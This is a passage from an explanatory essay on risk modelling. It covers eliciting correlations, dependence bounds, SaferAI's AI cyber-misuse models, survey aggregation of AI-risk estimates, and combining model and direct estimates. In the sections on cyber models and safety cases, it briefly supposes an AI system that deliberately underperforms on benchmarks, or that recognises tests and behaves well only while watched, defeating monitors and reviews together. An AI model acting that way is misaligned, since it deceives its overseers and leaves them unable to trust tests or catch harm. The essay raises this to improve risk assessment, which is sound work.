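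When there are no data on how components move together, analysts have to rely on people's judgement to estimate the correlations. They can ask for a correlation directly, or ask a conditional question such as "If attempts turn out to be above your median estimate, how likely is it that damage will be too?" They can also ask for a probability of concordance. *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance* (Ramousse, Mendoza-Lugo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two Dutch men picked at random. If one is taller, what is the chance that he is also heavier? An answer of 50% means that height and weight are unrelated, and 100% means that they always rise together.

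If the dependence is Gaussian, the probability of concordance c converts into a correlation:

ρ = sin(π(c − 0.5))

Answers of 60%, 70% and 80% imply correlations of 0.31, 0.59 and 0.81. A person who says 60% instead of 70% therefore nearly halves the implied correlation, although the two answers may feel similar.

Studies disagree about how well people judge dependence. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods of eliciting these judgements in two experiments. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method, and people found it the least difficult. Experience with the quantities and training in the method helped somewhat, and averaging one person's answers from several methods could also help.

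In *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014) found large errors when they asked 14 graduate students and researchers how sulphur dioxide from power stations was related to fine particles in the air in Alabama. Many of the questions were hard because they concerned the relationship with one station after allowing for up to four others. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error was about 0.4. When people gave correlations, or ratios of correlations, the average error was 0.23 for a model based on the original data and 0.46 for a model whose correlations the experimenters had altered. People may have relied partly on their sense of how pollution behaves, which would help only with the realistic model.

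An error of 0.4 can matter greatly in a model with many components, where even a correlation of 0.1 noticeably widens the range. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues found that skill at estimating single quantities did not automatically carry over to estimating dependence, so an analyst cannot simply pick the people who are best at the former. Giving more weight to people who had done well on dependence improved the combined estimate.

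One person can also give different answers to equivalent questions. Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, van de Schoot-Hubeek and colleagues (2017), in *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, asked four behavioural scientists how IQ was related to school performance among pupils with severe behavioural problems. Each expert marked a correlation on a scale, then placed 20 stickers, each worth 5% probability, to show their uncertainty. The researchers checked these judgments with a concordance question. For pupils without autism, one expert marked a correlation of 0.46 but gave a concordance answer implying 0.25. The experts could then move their stickers.

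These questions concern differences between people, where the meaning of concordance is obvious. A risk model often needs the correlation between uncertainties about single quantities, such as next year's number of attacks and the average damage they will do. There is only one next year, so the expert has to imagine two ways it might turn out and judge whether the one with more attacks would also have higher average damage.

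Sometimes people know more about a total than about the dependence between its parts. The city in an earlier example expected flood damage in each of three districts to have a standard deviation of $4 million. If the city knows from experience that the total has a standard deviation of $9.8 million, and every pair of districts has the same correlation, that correlation must be 0.5. Werner and colleagues describe a general version of this method, called probabilistic inversion. Usually many joint distributions fit the known result, so the analyst needs a further rule for choosing among them.

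### Correlations that cannot all be true

A set of correlations can be impossible even if each one looks reasonable. Suppose an expert thinks that A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, but that B and C are uncorrelated. If each has a variance of 1, the variance of B + C − 2A is 1 + 1 + 4 − 3.6 − 3.6, or −1.2. A variance can't be negative, so no three quantities can have these correlations. A table of correlations is coherent only if every weighted sum of the components has a variance of at least zero.

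For three components, once two of the correlations are known, the third must lie between:

ρ₁₂ρ₁₃ − √((1 − ρ₁₂²)(1 − ρ₁₃²)) and ρ₁₂ρ₁₃ + √((1 − ρ₁₂²)(1 − ρ₁₃²))

If A has a correlation of 0.5 with B and 0.7 with C, the correlation between B and C can be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with both, the correlation between B and C must be at least 0.62.

Ramousse and colleagues used software that calculates this range after each answer. Five experts answered ten questions about the condition of ventilation equipment in buildings, and anyone who gave an impossible answer saw the permitted range and could revise that answer or earlier ones. Three experts had to revise repeatedly because they had given high correlations. One of the three understood the mathematics but complained that the limits kept him from expressing his experience. These three also scored worst on a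 test about hourly rainfall at three Dutch weather stations, for which the answers were known. The researchers advise against using the resulting model in practice, though they think concordance questions deserve further study.

*Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023) recommends collecting all of an expert's answers first, then showing the expert the range permitted for each answer given the others. If the expert instead answers in sequence and changes only the latest answer, the early answers restrict the later ones, so the order of the questions can affect the result.

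### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

An analyst who does not trust any estimate of the dependence can still limit its effect. If two events have probabilities p and q, the Fréchet limits on the probability that both happen are:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. If A happens in 90% of cases and B in 80%, they must happen together in at least 70%, because the cases with A, B or both can't exceed 100%. The thief needs a password and an approved payment, which have overall probabilities of 20% and 14%, so the limits are 0% and 14%. Both the correct 6.4% and the 2.8% that the company would get by assuming independence fall within this range.

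For an OR rule, the limits are:

max(p, q) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, p + q)

How useful these limits are depends on how the components combine to cause a disaster. If any of five routes could cause it, and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the total is between 1 and 5 in 1,000 whatever the dependence. That may be all a decision-maker needs. But if a disaster requires two backup systems to fail, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limits are zero and 1 in 1,000, while assuming independence would give 1 in a million. Relative to the probabilities involved, the limits are therefore widest for backup systems, where analysts most need to know the dependence.

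Knowing a little about the dependence can narrow the limits. If the company is sure that an attacker who gets a password is no less likely than others to fool the finance department, the lower limit rises from zero to 2.8%, the figure that assumes independence, while the upper limit stays at 14%.

For uncertain quantities rather than events, full correlation is not always the worst case. Suppose two lognormal factors each have a 5% chance of being more than five times their median. The chance that their product is more than 25 times its median is 1% if they are independent and 5% if they are fully correlated. It can reach 10% if both factors are always in their top 10% at the same time and, within that top 10%, the highest values of one coincide with the lowest values of the other. Multiplying the upper limits of all the components can therefore understate the risk, though few real causes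 would produce this pattern.

Analysts may not know each component's distribution either. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves that enclose every distribution consistent with what they do know. Suppose that a disease outbreak would cost between 5 million and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million. The chance that it costs more than 15 million could be zero, but it can't exceed 50%, because otherwise the mean would be above 10 million even if every other outcome cost only 5 million. Ferson and colleagues, who objected to assuming independence by default, helped develop methods for calculating with p-boxes. According to Iskandar, many applications of these methods still assume that the components are independent.

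### The herd inspection model

Iskandar's example includes p-boxes and several kinds of dependence. Someone importing a herd of animals must decide how many to test for a disease. Testing costs money, a positive result leads to the destruction of the herd, and an undetected infection can cause an outbreak. The cost of an outbreak has the p-box just described, and the infection probability has one that runs from 0.02% to 0.32% with a median of 0.16%. The test detects about 85% of infected animals and clears about 90% of healthy ones, and each rate has an ordinary probability distribution.

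To find the bounds, Iskandar divides each of the four inputs into 20 slices of equal probability, which makes 160,000 combinations, and computes the smallest and largest expected loss in each combination. Iskandar then searches for the distributions of probability across the combinations that make a high loss most likely and least likely, without changing the probability of any slice or breaking any assumption about dependence.

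Iskandar ran eleven scenarios with different assumptions about dependence. The lower limit on the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million was zero in all of them. These are some of the upper limits:

| Assumption about dependence | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| All four inputs are independent | 47.7% |
| A Gaussian copula links infection probability and outbreak cost | 46.4% |
| Gaussian copulas link all the inputs | 47.7% |
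| The dependence between infection probability and outbreak cost is unknown | 50.2% |
| The dependence between those two inputs and the test's accuracy is unknown | 52.5% |

Specifying a dependence did not always widen the interval. One Gaussian copula narrowed it by 1.3 percentage points compared with independence, and leaving dependence unknown widened it by at most 4.8 points. Some smaller differences in the study are probably numerical error. For example, the upper limit was 47.5% when the dependence between the test's two accuracy rates was unknown, but it should be at least the 47.7% found for independence, because unknown dependence includes independence as one possibility.

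In this example, dependence matters much less than ignorance about the inputs themselves. Even with complete independence, the interval runs from zero to 47.7%. However, no scenario leaves every dependence unknown. The one with the highest limit still assumes that infection probability and outbreak cost are independent, and uses a Gaussian copula for the two accuracy rates. The example is also small. A model with 20 p-boxes and only five slices each would have about 95 trillion combinations, so an analyst would have to sample them or approximate the model with a simpler one.

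### Are the bounds too wide and the correlations too precise?

A fair criticism of bounds is that an interval from zero to 47.7% gives little guidance. Bounds also include forms of dependence that nobody believes in. In the password example, the lower limit of zero requires that no attacker who could get a password could also fool the finance department.

Wide bounds can still settle a decision. If the company will accept a risk of up to 20%, an upper bound of 14% is low enough that it doesn't need to study dependence. If it will accept only 10%, whether the risk is acceptable depends on how the components are related, so it is worth finding out how much attackers differ in skill. When comparing two options, the company can safely choose one whose worst possible expected result is better than the other's best. If the intervals overlap, a cautious company could choose the option with the better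 worst case, but it might then be spending money to guard against a pattern of dependence that is almost impossible.

The opposite objection is that guessed correlations are falsely precise, and the errors that Morales-Nápoles and colleagues found partly support it. But treating components as independent is also a guess, because it sets every correlation to zero. Iskandar argues that analysts should defend independence like any other assumption. If they know that two components depend on the same economy or the same expert, zero may be the least defensible value.

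An analyst can run the model with several correlations, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.6. If the decision is the same at all three, the exact correlation doesn't matter. If the decision changes, the simulation can draw the correlation from a distribution, such as one that an expert has built from stickers. The result then reflects uncertainty about the dependence as well as about the components.

### Why none of this repairs a wrong structure

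A copula changes how often component values occur together, but not the rule that combines them. If the finance director's equation still left out the bank's refunds, every simulated loss would be twice the true loss, whatever the correlations.

Bounds also cover only the routes included in the model, so they don't guarantee a limit on the total risk. The 14% limit on theft covers only outsiders who need a password. If there is also a 10% chance that an employee steals the money, the true probability of theft could be as high as 24%. Adding a common parent changes the model's structure, but it accounts only for dependence between the listed components and doesn't add a missing route.

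Iskandar notes that the bounds can also mislead, however cautious they are, if the information behind them is biased. For example, if the outbreak costs come from a country with unusually good veterinary services, the true cost might exceed the 20 million limit, even though that limit allows for every possible dependence.

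## How do models of AI risk handle structure and dependence?

Missing routes and correlated components cause errors even in reactor models, which engineers have refined for decades. AI risk models face the same problems, with almost no record of past harm to check against. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Their organisation, SaferAI, published its own method and a set of cyberattack models in December 2025. It listed most of its simplifying assumptions, so readers can work out whether each one raises or lowers the estimated risk.

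### SaferAI's method

The method estimates expected harm with four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, then for attackers who use increasingly capable AI systems. They measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experts look at one task and estimate what attackers could achieve with an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder.

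The chance of success gets the most detailed treatment. Murray and colleagues favour dividing an attack into small steps because experts find narrow questions easier and benchmarks test narrow skills. Defenders can also use a detailed model to see which step to strengthen. But finer steps can make the estimate worse. An expert who judges whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on knowledge of past intrusions by any route, while a list of specific routes will miss some. Different experts may also picture different attacks, so their combined estimates describe no attack that could really happen.

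As a compromise, Murray and colleagues keep splitting an attack into steps until an expert can estimate each one. They leave out steps the attack doesn't need and steps whose failure an earlier step already covers. They also stop splitting when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers achieve it. For example, if records show that 20% of attacks get past a defence, splitting that step further would replace the model's best evidence with guesses.

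They tested whether a reviewer would catch mistakes by falsifying three of a model's 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and covered only wrong values. A test of structure would delete a route or add an unnecessary step. The car mechanics barely noticed the missing branches of a fault tree, which suggests that experts would do worse on a test of structure.

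### What the nine cyber models assume

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They build each chain from a standard list of 14 things attackers may need to do, such as getting into a network or stealing data. In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

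Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, as the chain rule requires. Some steps happen several times in one attack, and an attacker who has found a method once can often reuse it. The researchers therefore ask for a single probability that covers every use. If the first use succeeds 50% of the time and each of two later uses succeeds 90% of the time after that, the combined probability is 41%. Treating the three uses as independent, at 50% each, gives 13%. If experts don't raise their later estimates enough to reflect earlier successes, the result will still be too low.

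Several other choices also push the estimates down:

- **Missing routes.** The method sets every leak term to zero for simplicity, so a route that nobody listed adds nothing to the risk.
- **Required steps.** An attacker must succeed at every step in the chain. The models do not allow for partial success.
- **Choice of scenarios.** The method's example categories of attacker, target and type of attack give 560 combinations, and the researchers modelled nine scenarios. They favoured familiar attacks over new ones that AI might make possible.
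- **Steps that are already easy.** The method does not estimate AI's effect on steps that succeed more than 85% of the time without it. If a chain has three steps at 90% and AI makes all three certain, the model misses a 37% increase in the chance of success.
- **Extreme losses.** Experts give a range for the average damage, not for the damage in a single attack. Murray and colleagues say that this probably understates the risk when a few attacks cause most of the harm.

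The equation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn from failure, so the hundredth phishing attempt may be better than the first. With a fixed chance of 1%, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt doubles to 2% after the first 50, the overall chance rises to 78%. A model with a fixed chance leaves out this increase unless the expert's estimate already allows for learning.

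Two assumptions have the opposite effect. The cyber models assume that safeguards never limit attackers' access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. The method also treats alternative routes to the same goal as independent. As with the attacker and the five databases, this usually makes success look too likely. If two independent routes each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51%. If half of attackers succeed on each route 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, each route still works 30% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one works is 47%.

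In this example, the dependence matters less than the combining rule. Some attackers can try only one route, perhaps because a failed attempt would expose them. The cyber models handle this case with a separate rule called CHOICE, which would give 30% instead of 51%.

Murray and colleagues point out a missing correlation between the number of attackers and the chance of success, since more people would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed. The model includes part of this link, because experts estimate both factors for the same level of AI ability and can raise both as AI improves, but it does not link their remaining uncertainty about the two. Suppose 20 and 100 attackers a year are equally likely, each attacker makes one attempt, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Multiplying the averages, 60 and 6%, gives 3.6 successful attacks a year. If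 the two high values always occur together, the average is 5.2, and the chance of the worst result, 10 successful attacks, rises from 25% to 50%.

Nobody knows how large most of these effects are, so there is no good way to add them up. The ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it should be more reliable than either figure, since many errors affect both. If a model omits half of the routes and AI doubles the risk from every route, the model's ratio will still be correct. The errors do not cancel if AI mainly raises the risk from the omitted routes. Suppose the included routes and the omitted routes each carry a total risk of 1%, and AI raises the first to 2% and the second to 5%. The overall risk is then 3.5 times as high, but the model's estimate only doubles.

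All nine models also share a source of error, because they infer AI's effect from the same two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which have 40 tasks each. If testers fail to bring out a system's full ability, or if the system deliberately does badly, every model will understate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty if they added it to the models.

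Suppose the nine risks are equally large, and each has a 10% chance of being five times higher than estimated because of poor testing. If these errors were independent, the chance that the total was more than three times the estimate would be about 1 in 1,100. If one testing failure caused all nine errors, the chance would be 10%.

### Drawing every factor from one expert

SaferAI's method allows for dependence between an expert's estimates of different factors, which many models ignore. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's answers. This is possible because the same people estimate all the factors in a model.

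Suppose two experts estimate the chances of six steps towards a disaster. One gives every step 90% and the other gives every step 30%. The first expert's answers multiply to 53% and the second's to 0.07%, so keeping each expert's answers together gives a mean of 27%. If a simulation instead picks an expert at random for each step, the average for each step is 60%, and the mean of the product is 0.6⁶, or 5%. On average, only one run in 32 takes all six answers from the same expert, and the rest mix the answers into a set that neither expert gave.

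Which result is better depends on why the experts disagree. The 27% is correct if one of them has the right general outlook and nobody knows which, while the 5% is correct if the six steps raise unrelated questions and either expert could be right about each. Keeping each expert's answers together can also lower the result. If one expert gave 90% to the first three steps and 30% to the last three, and the other did the reverse, each expert's answers would multiply to 2%, but averaging the two experts at each step before multiplying would still give 5%.

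The device captures only the disagreements between experts, not correlations within one expert's uncertainty, such as the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. It also needs experts whose views really differ. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one of the nine cyber models, but human panels were too slow and costly to use for all of them, so the researchers also used language models to play the part of experts.

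Simulated experts may share most of their errors. If five of them were as alike as the repeated answers that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected from small language models, averaging them would reduce the typical error by only 4%. Larger models with detailed instructions to play different people may vary more. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially about highly capable AI. Their ranges could be narrower simply because one model gave much the same answer for each expert.

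### Mixing answers from different people

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, mixes survey answers step by step and reaches a much lower estimate than most of the respondents did. Bates surveyed 42 people from online forums with an interest in AI risk, using six steps adapted from Carlsmith's and assuming that people would invent artificial general intelligence. The respondents' direct estimates of the risk that such a system would escape control and cause a catastrophe averaged 23%. Multiplying their average answers for the six steps gave 19%.

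A computer then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, using a randomly chosen respondent's answer for each step. The geometric mean of these forecasts was about 1.6%, and about half of them were below 3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

Bates's explanation is that low answers affect a product more than high ones. In a chain where most people give 60% to each step, one answer of 10% divides the product by six, while one of 100% multiplies it by only 1.7. This explains why so many of the artificial forecasts are very low, but it does not lower their ordinary mean, which is still the product of the mean answers for each step if the answers to different steps are independent.

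Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In that paper, the uncertain quantity is the number of civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains 10 billion other civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising. In Bates's essay, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. If a coin toss decided whether the risk of catastrophe was 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe before the toss would be the ordinary mean, 18%.

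Commenters on the essay objected to the mixing and to the geometric mean. One suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the artificial forecasts, and Bates reported the figures. The table shows them alongside the two-expert example. The geometric means are of the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| How the answers are combined | Two experts, ordinary mean | Two experts, geometric mean | Survey, ordinary mean | Survey, geometric mean |
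|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 27% | 2.8% | 17% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed step by step | 5% | 2.0% | 10% | 1.6% |

Mixing reduces the survey's ordinary mean from 17% to 10%, so the objection about correlation is right. But the choice of average matters more, because the geometric mean is only about a sixth or a seventh of the ordinary mean whether or not the answers are mixed.

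Some commenters cited evidence that the geometric mean of odds works well for combining several people's forecasts of the same event. However, Bates also treats the 5,000 forecasts as worlds we might live in, each with its own level of risk. On that reading, the overall probability is the ordinary mean, because a world with a 50% risk raises the chance of catastrophe far more than a world with a 1% risk lowers it.

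The 1.6% also depends heavily on extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Mixing respondents' answers spreads the influence of extreme ones. A respondent who gives very low probabilities for three steps affects about 7% of the artificial forecasts, but would affect only one in 42 (about 2%) if each respondent's answers stayed together.

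Bates accepted that the method can't handle correlated answers and called this the strongest objection to the essay. Respondents' answers to different steps were more often positively than negatively correlated, as were those of Carlsmith's reviewers. Bates thought the correlations were too weak to overturn the conclusion, but they are strong enough to make the ordinary mean about 40% too low. The distribution is still skewed when each person's answers are kept together, with a minority of high estimates accounting for much of the average.

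That can matter for decisions, as Bates argued with the example of a house that has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Suppose a builder says that houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance of fire, and all the others have a 1% chance. The owner should then believe there is about an 18% chance that the house is one of the dangerous ones. Finding out who did the wiring would be worth a lot, because a dangerous house needs rewiring and a safe one needs nothing. Until the owner finds out, the chance of a fire this year is still 10%.

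All 5,000 forecasts also share one structure, in which six things must go wrong in turn. Bates merged some of the steps to leave four, which made very low forecasts less common but had little effect on the geometric mean. Neither version includes a catastrophe that skips a step. One commenter argued that a survey about the many things that must go right to avoid a catastrophe could have produced an equally misleading estimate in the other direction.

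### Arguments that an AI system is safe

An AI developer can write a safety case instead of estimating the risk directly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Some researchers assign a probability to each claim in the argument and multiply the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues warn that this often assumes, without good reason, that the claims are independent, and that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim.

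If an argument needs ten claims to be true and each has a 99% chance, multiplying the probabilities gives about 90%. By the same calculation, a developer would have to be 99.99% sure of each claim to be 99.9% sure of the whole argument. Assuming independence usually understates how confident the developer should be, because evidence that supports one claim often supports others. The error is limited, since with ten claims at 99% each, the chance that all are true is between 90% and 99% however the claims depend on each other.

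However, if the argument has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance of disaster can be well below 10%. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 5% if the argument is unsound and close to zero if it is sound. Ord and colleagues' formula then gives an overall risk of about 0.5%.

Independence is a far more dangerous assumption when a developer relies on several safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent harm. Suppose a developer trains a system to behave well, uses a second system to monitor it, and has people review its work. If each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions and they fail independently, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000. But a single weakness might defeat all three. For example, a system that can recognise when it is being tested might behave well during training, monitoring and review, and misbehave only when it expects nobody to notice. If a fifth of each safeguard's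 failures come from such a shared weakness, the beta-factor formula gives a joint failure rate of about 2%, 20 times the rate under independence.

Testing the safeguards separately cannot reveal a shared weakness, because each would still fail 10% of the time. The developer would have to test all three on the same dangerous actions and count how often they fail together. In 1,000 tests, about 20 joint failures would point to a shared weakness, since independent safeguards would produce about one. Even this test covers only the kinds of dangerous action the developer thinks to include.

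Safety cases can also miss whole routes to harm. Touzet and colleagues note that the writer of a safety case looks for enough evidence to support a claim of safety and does not try to map every way the system could cause harm. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that this encourages people to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. They recommend using risk models as evidence within a safety case, but not replacing the models with a safety case.

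### Newer proposals and official guidance

Touzet and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. With only three conditional probabilities in the chain, experts have fewer chances to revise their estimates too little, but each probability has to cover much more. The method uses broad bands of likelihood instead of exact figures, which suits events with little data. Elija Perrier proposes combining copulas with Markov chains, in which the probability of each stage depends on the outcome of the one before.

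Researchers have not yet agreed on an approach. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list how to capture interdependencies as an unsolved problem on which scientists have not reached a consensus. They also ask how to combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results, usage data and incident reports, in one model. Each kind can have its own errors, so combining them could make the shared benchmark error in SaferAI's models matter less.

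The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to risk modelling and lets developers express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code also requires developers to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that understate a system's abilities and for safeguards that people get around.

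A margin can protect against dependence that a model leaves out, but only if it is large enough. In the example of attackers whose numbers rise with their chance of success, adding 44% to the estimate would correct the mean. In the example of the three safeguards, the developer would have to multiply the estimate by 20. A developer who has never tested the safeguards together cannot tell which of these margins is closer to what it needs.

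## How should a decomposed estimate and a direct estimate be used together?

A safety margin is a crude way to allow for what a risk model leaves out. An analyst can also compare the model's result with a direct estimate of the same risk. Both are imperfect measurements of the same quantity, so a weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either.

### The best weight

Let m be the typical error in the logarithm of the model's result, including any structural error, and let d be the typical error in the logarithm of the direct estimate. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. If the model gets weight w and the direct estimate gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the combined logarithm is:

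w²m² + (1 − w)²d² + 2w(1 − w)ρdm

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this error smallest:

w = (d² − ρdm) / (d² + m² − 2ρdm)

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace this method to a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger on combining pairs of forecasts. The method assumes that neither estimate is too high or too low on average, so the analyst should first correct any known bias.

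In an example from the second section, direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 5, and a model with three independent component errors was typically off by a factor of 3.3. In natural logarithms, these errors are d ≈ 1.6 and m ≈ 1.2. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best weight on the model is 0.70 and the combined error is 1.09, or a factor of 3.0. If the model gives $100,000 and the direct estimate is $400,000, the combined estimate is 100,000^0.7 × 400,000^0.3, or about $150,000.

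| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the model | Typical factor with the best weight | Typical factor with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

At a correlation of 0.75, the direct estimate adds nothing. Above that, the formula gives it a negative weight, which is unreliable when m, d and ρ are guesses.

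They usually are guesses, and this matters in practice. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that Bates and Granger's weights have performed poorly on real data, and Wang and colleagues report that a plain average is hard to beat. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) attributes part of this to uncertainty about the weight, which adds a term to the error equal to the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, equal weighting misses the best weight by 0.2. An analyst whose guess at the weight is typically off by more than that would do better with equal weights.

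The evidence that such averages work comes mostly from business. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* compared statistical models with managers in five forecasting situations, and a combination beat both every time. On average, the combination explained a share of the variation 0.09, or 16%, higher than the better of the two did. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) studied about fifty experts who forecast sales of medicines and also found that a combination was usually the most accurate. The experts who deserved most weight had more experience and departed only modestly from the model. These were statistical models of monthly sales, with plenty of past results to learn from, so the findings apply to rare risks only by analogy.

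Averaging helps most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Wang and colleagues say that this rarely happens with forecasts, because forecasters use similar methods and overlapping information. Direct and decomposed estimates may fall on opposite sides more often, since direct answers in the almanac experiments tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high.

### When the judge has already seen the model

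People who know a model's result tend to move their own estimates towards it. Suppose the judge in the example would have said $400,000 but, after seeing the model's $100,000, moves halfway on the logarithmic scale and says $200,000. The model's result now counts twice, once directly and once through the judge's answer. An analyst who still gives the model a weight of 0.70 is effectively giving it 0.85, and the right weight to assign it has fallen to 0.39.

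The typical error grows only slightly here, from a factor of 3.0 to 3.1. The loss of information is more serious, because a hundredfold disagreement would have shrunk to tenfold before anybody noticed it. As the fault-tree experiments showed, a judge who studies an incomplete model may also overlook the causes it omits. It is therefore better to get the direct estimate first, in writing, preferably from someone who did not build the model.

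### What a large gap means

The denominator of the weighting formula, d² + m² − 2ρdm, is the average squared gap between the two logarithms, so it shows how much disagreement to expect. In the example, the estimates would typically differ by a factor of 5.4. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimates would differ by more than a factor of 27 about one time in twenty. A factor of 1,000 would be strong evidence that at least one estimate is much worse than the analyst assumed, in which case the weight is wrong too.

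Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point in a comment on the charity evaluator GiveWell's essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He argues that if two models give radically different answers with similar confidence, the sensible conclusion is that one of them is badly wrong, and the truth need not lie between the two answers.

Smaller gaps can be worth investigating too. The museum's model put the chance of a theft at 0.6%, while the record of similar museums suggested about 2%. Combining the two with a weight of 0.70 on the model gives 0.9%, which is closer to the true 2.6% but still only a third of it. Asking how thefts at the other museums happened would instead reveal the dishonest employees, and the security chief could then correct the model.

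The direction of the gap suggests where to look:

| Part of the model | If the model is far below the direct estimate | If the model is far above it |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | A route is missing | Two routes overlap |
| Steps | A step is unnecessary, or two steps count the same obstacle | A necessary step is missing |
| Dependence | Steps that must all happen share a cause | Alternative routes share a cause |
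| Component values | Nearly certain steps have probabilities that are too low | Very small fractions are too high |

The error may also be in the direct estimate. The person who made it may have had a recent disaster in mind, or compared the risk with the wrong past cases.

If the search finds nothing, the analyst has to decide whether the estimates disagree because both are noisy or because one is wrong. The weighting formula averages logarithms, which suits two noisy measurements of the same quantity. If the analyst thinks one of the two probabilities is right but has no idea which, the correct answer is their ordinary average, as it was for the Reactor Safety Study's control rods.

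### Adjusting the model until it looks right

The analyst may also be tempted to close a gap between the two estimates by adjusting the components. If the chief thinks 2% is about right, raising the chance of an attempted robbery from 20% to 67% will make the model produce that figure. The total is then more accurate, but the model is worse because it greatly overstates the danger from gangs and still omits employees.

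Agreement between two estimates also loses its value as evidence when someone has adjusted them to agree. Cotton-Barratt warns against putting much confidence in models that agree for this reason. Carlsmith's shorter chain had this weakness, since he tried to make it consistent with the longer one.

A correction is legitimate when the analyst has a reason for it other than the answer it gives. The analyst can test this by asking whether they would have accepted the same correction if it had widened the gap between the two estimates. Keeping the first version of both estimates lets a reader see how much of the final agreement came from new evidence. The analyst should also check models that agree with the direct estimate, because otherwise errors that produce the expected answer will be missed.

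### Building several models

The handbook chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends making several estimates of each quantity where possible, and suggests that forecasters can also break a problem down in several ways and reconcile the results into one figure. The finance director, for example, multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage to get a yearly loss of $100,000. A second model might start from the whole industry's losses. If those are $600 million a year and the firm handles 1 in 2,000 of the industry's invoices, its share is $300,000.

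The threefold difference might have an innocent explanation, such as unusually careful staff. But it might also lead the director to notice that the first model counts only detected forgeries. A second model that split "attempts" into attempts by post and by email would not have revealed the undetected ones, because it would have used the same records.

Averaging several models helps more when the models differ more. If three models each have a typical error of a factor of 3.3, their average is off by a factor of about 2.0 if the errors are independent, 2.7 if they correlate at 0.5, and 3.1 if they correlate at 0.8. If two of the three models are almost the same, an equal average gives their shared assumptions two-thirds of the weight, which can make the estimate worse.

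Little direct evidence supports the advice. The success of averaged forecasts supports it indirectly, but those forecasts usually come from methods with known track records. For a new risk, the stronger reason to build a second model is that it may reveal a mistake in the first.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky distinguishes sequence thinking from cluster thinking in an essay for the organisation. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into key questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, they consider the decision from several perspectives and limit each one's influence according to how robust it is, meaning how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and thought. A decomposed risk model is a form of sequence thinking, but both the model and a direct estimate could be perspectives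 in a cluster.

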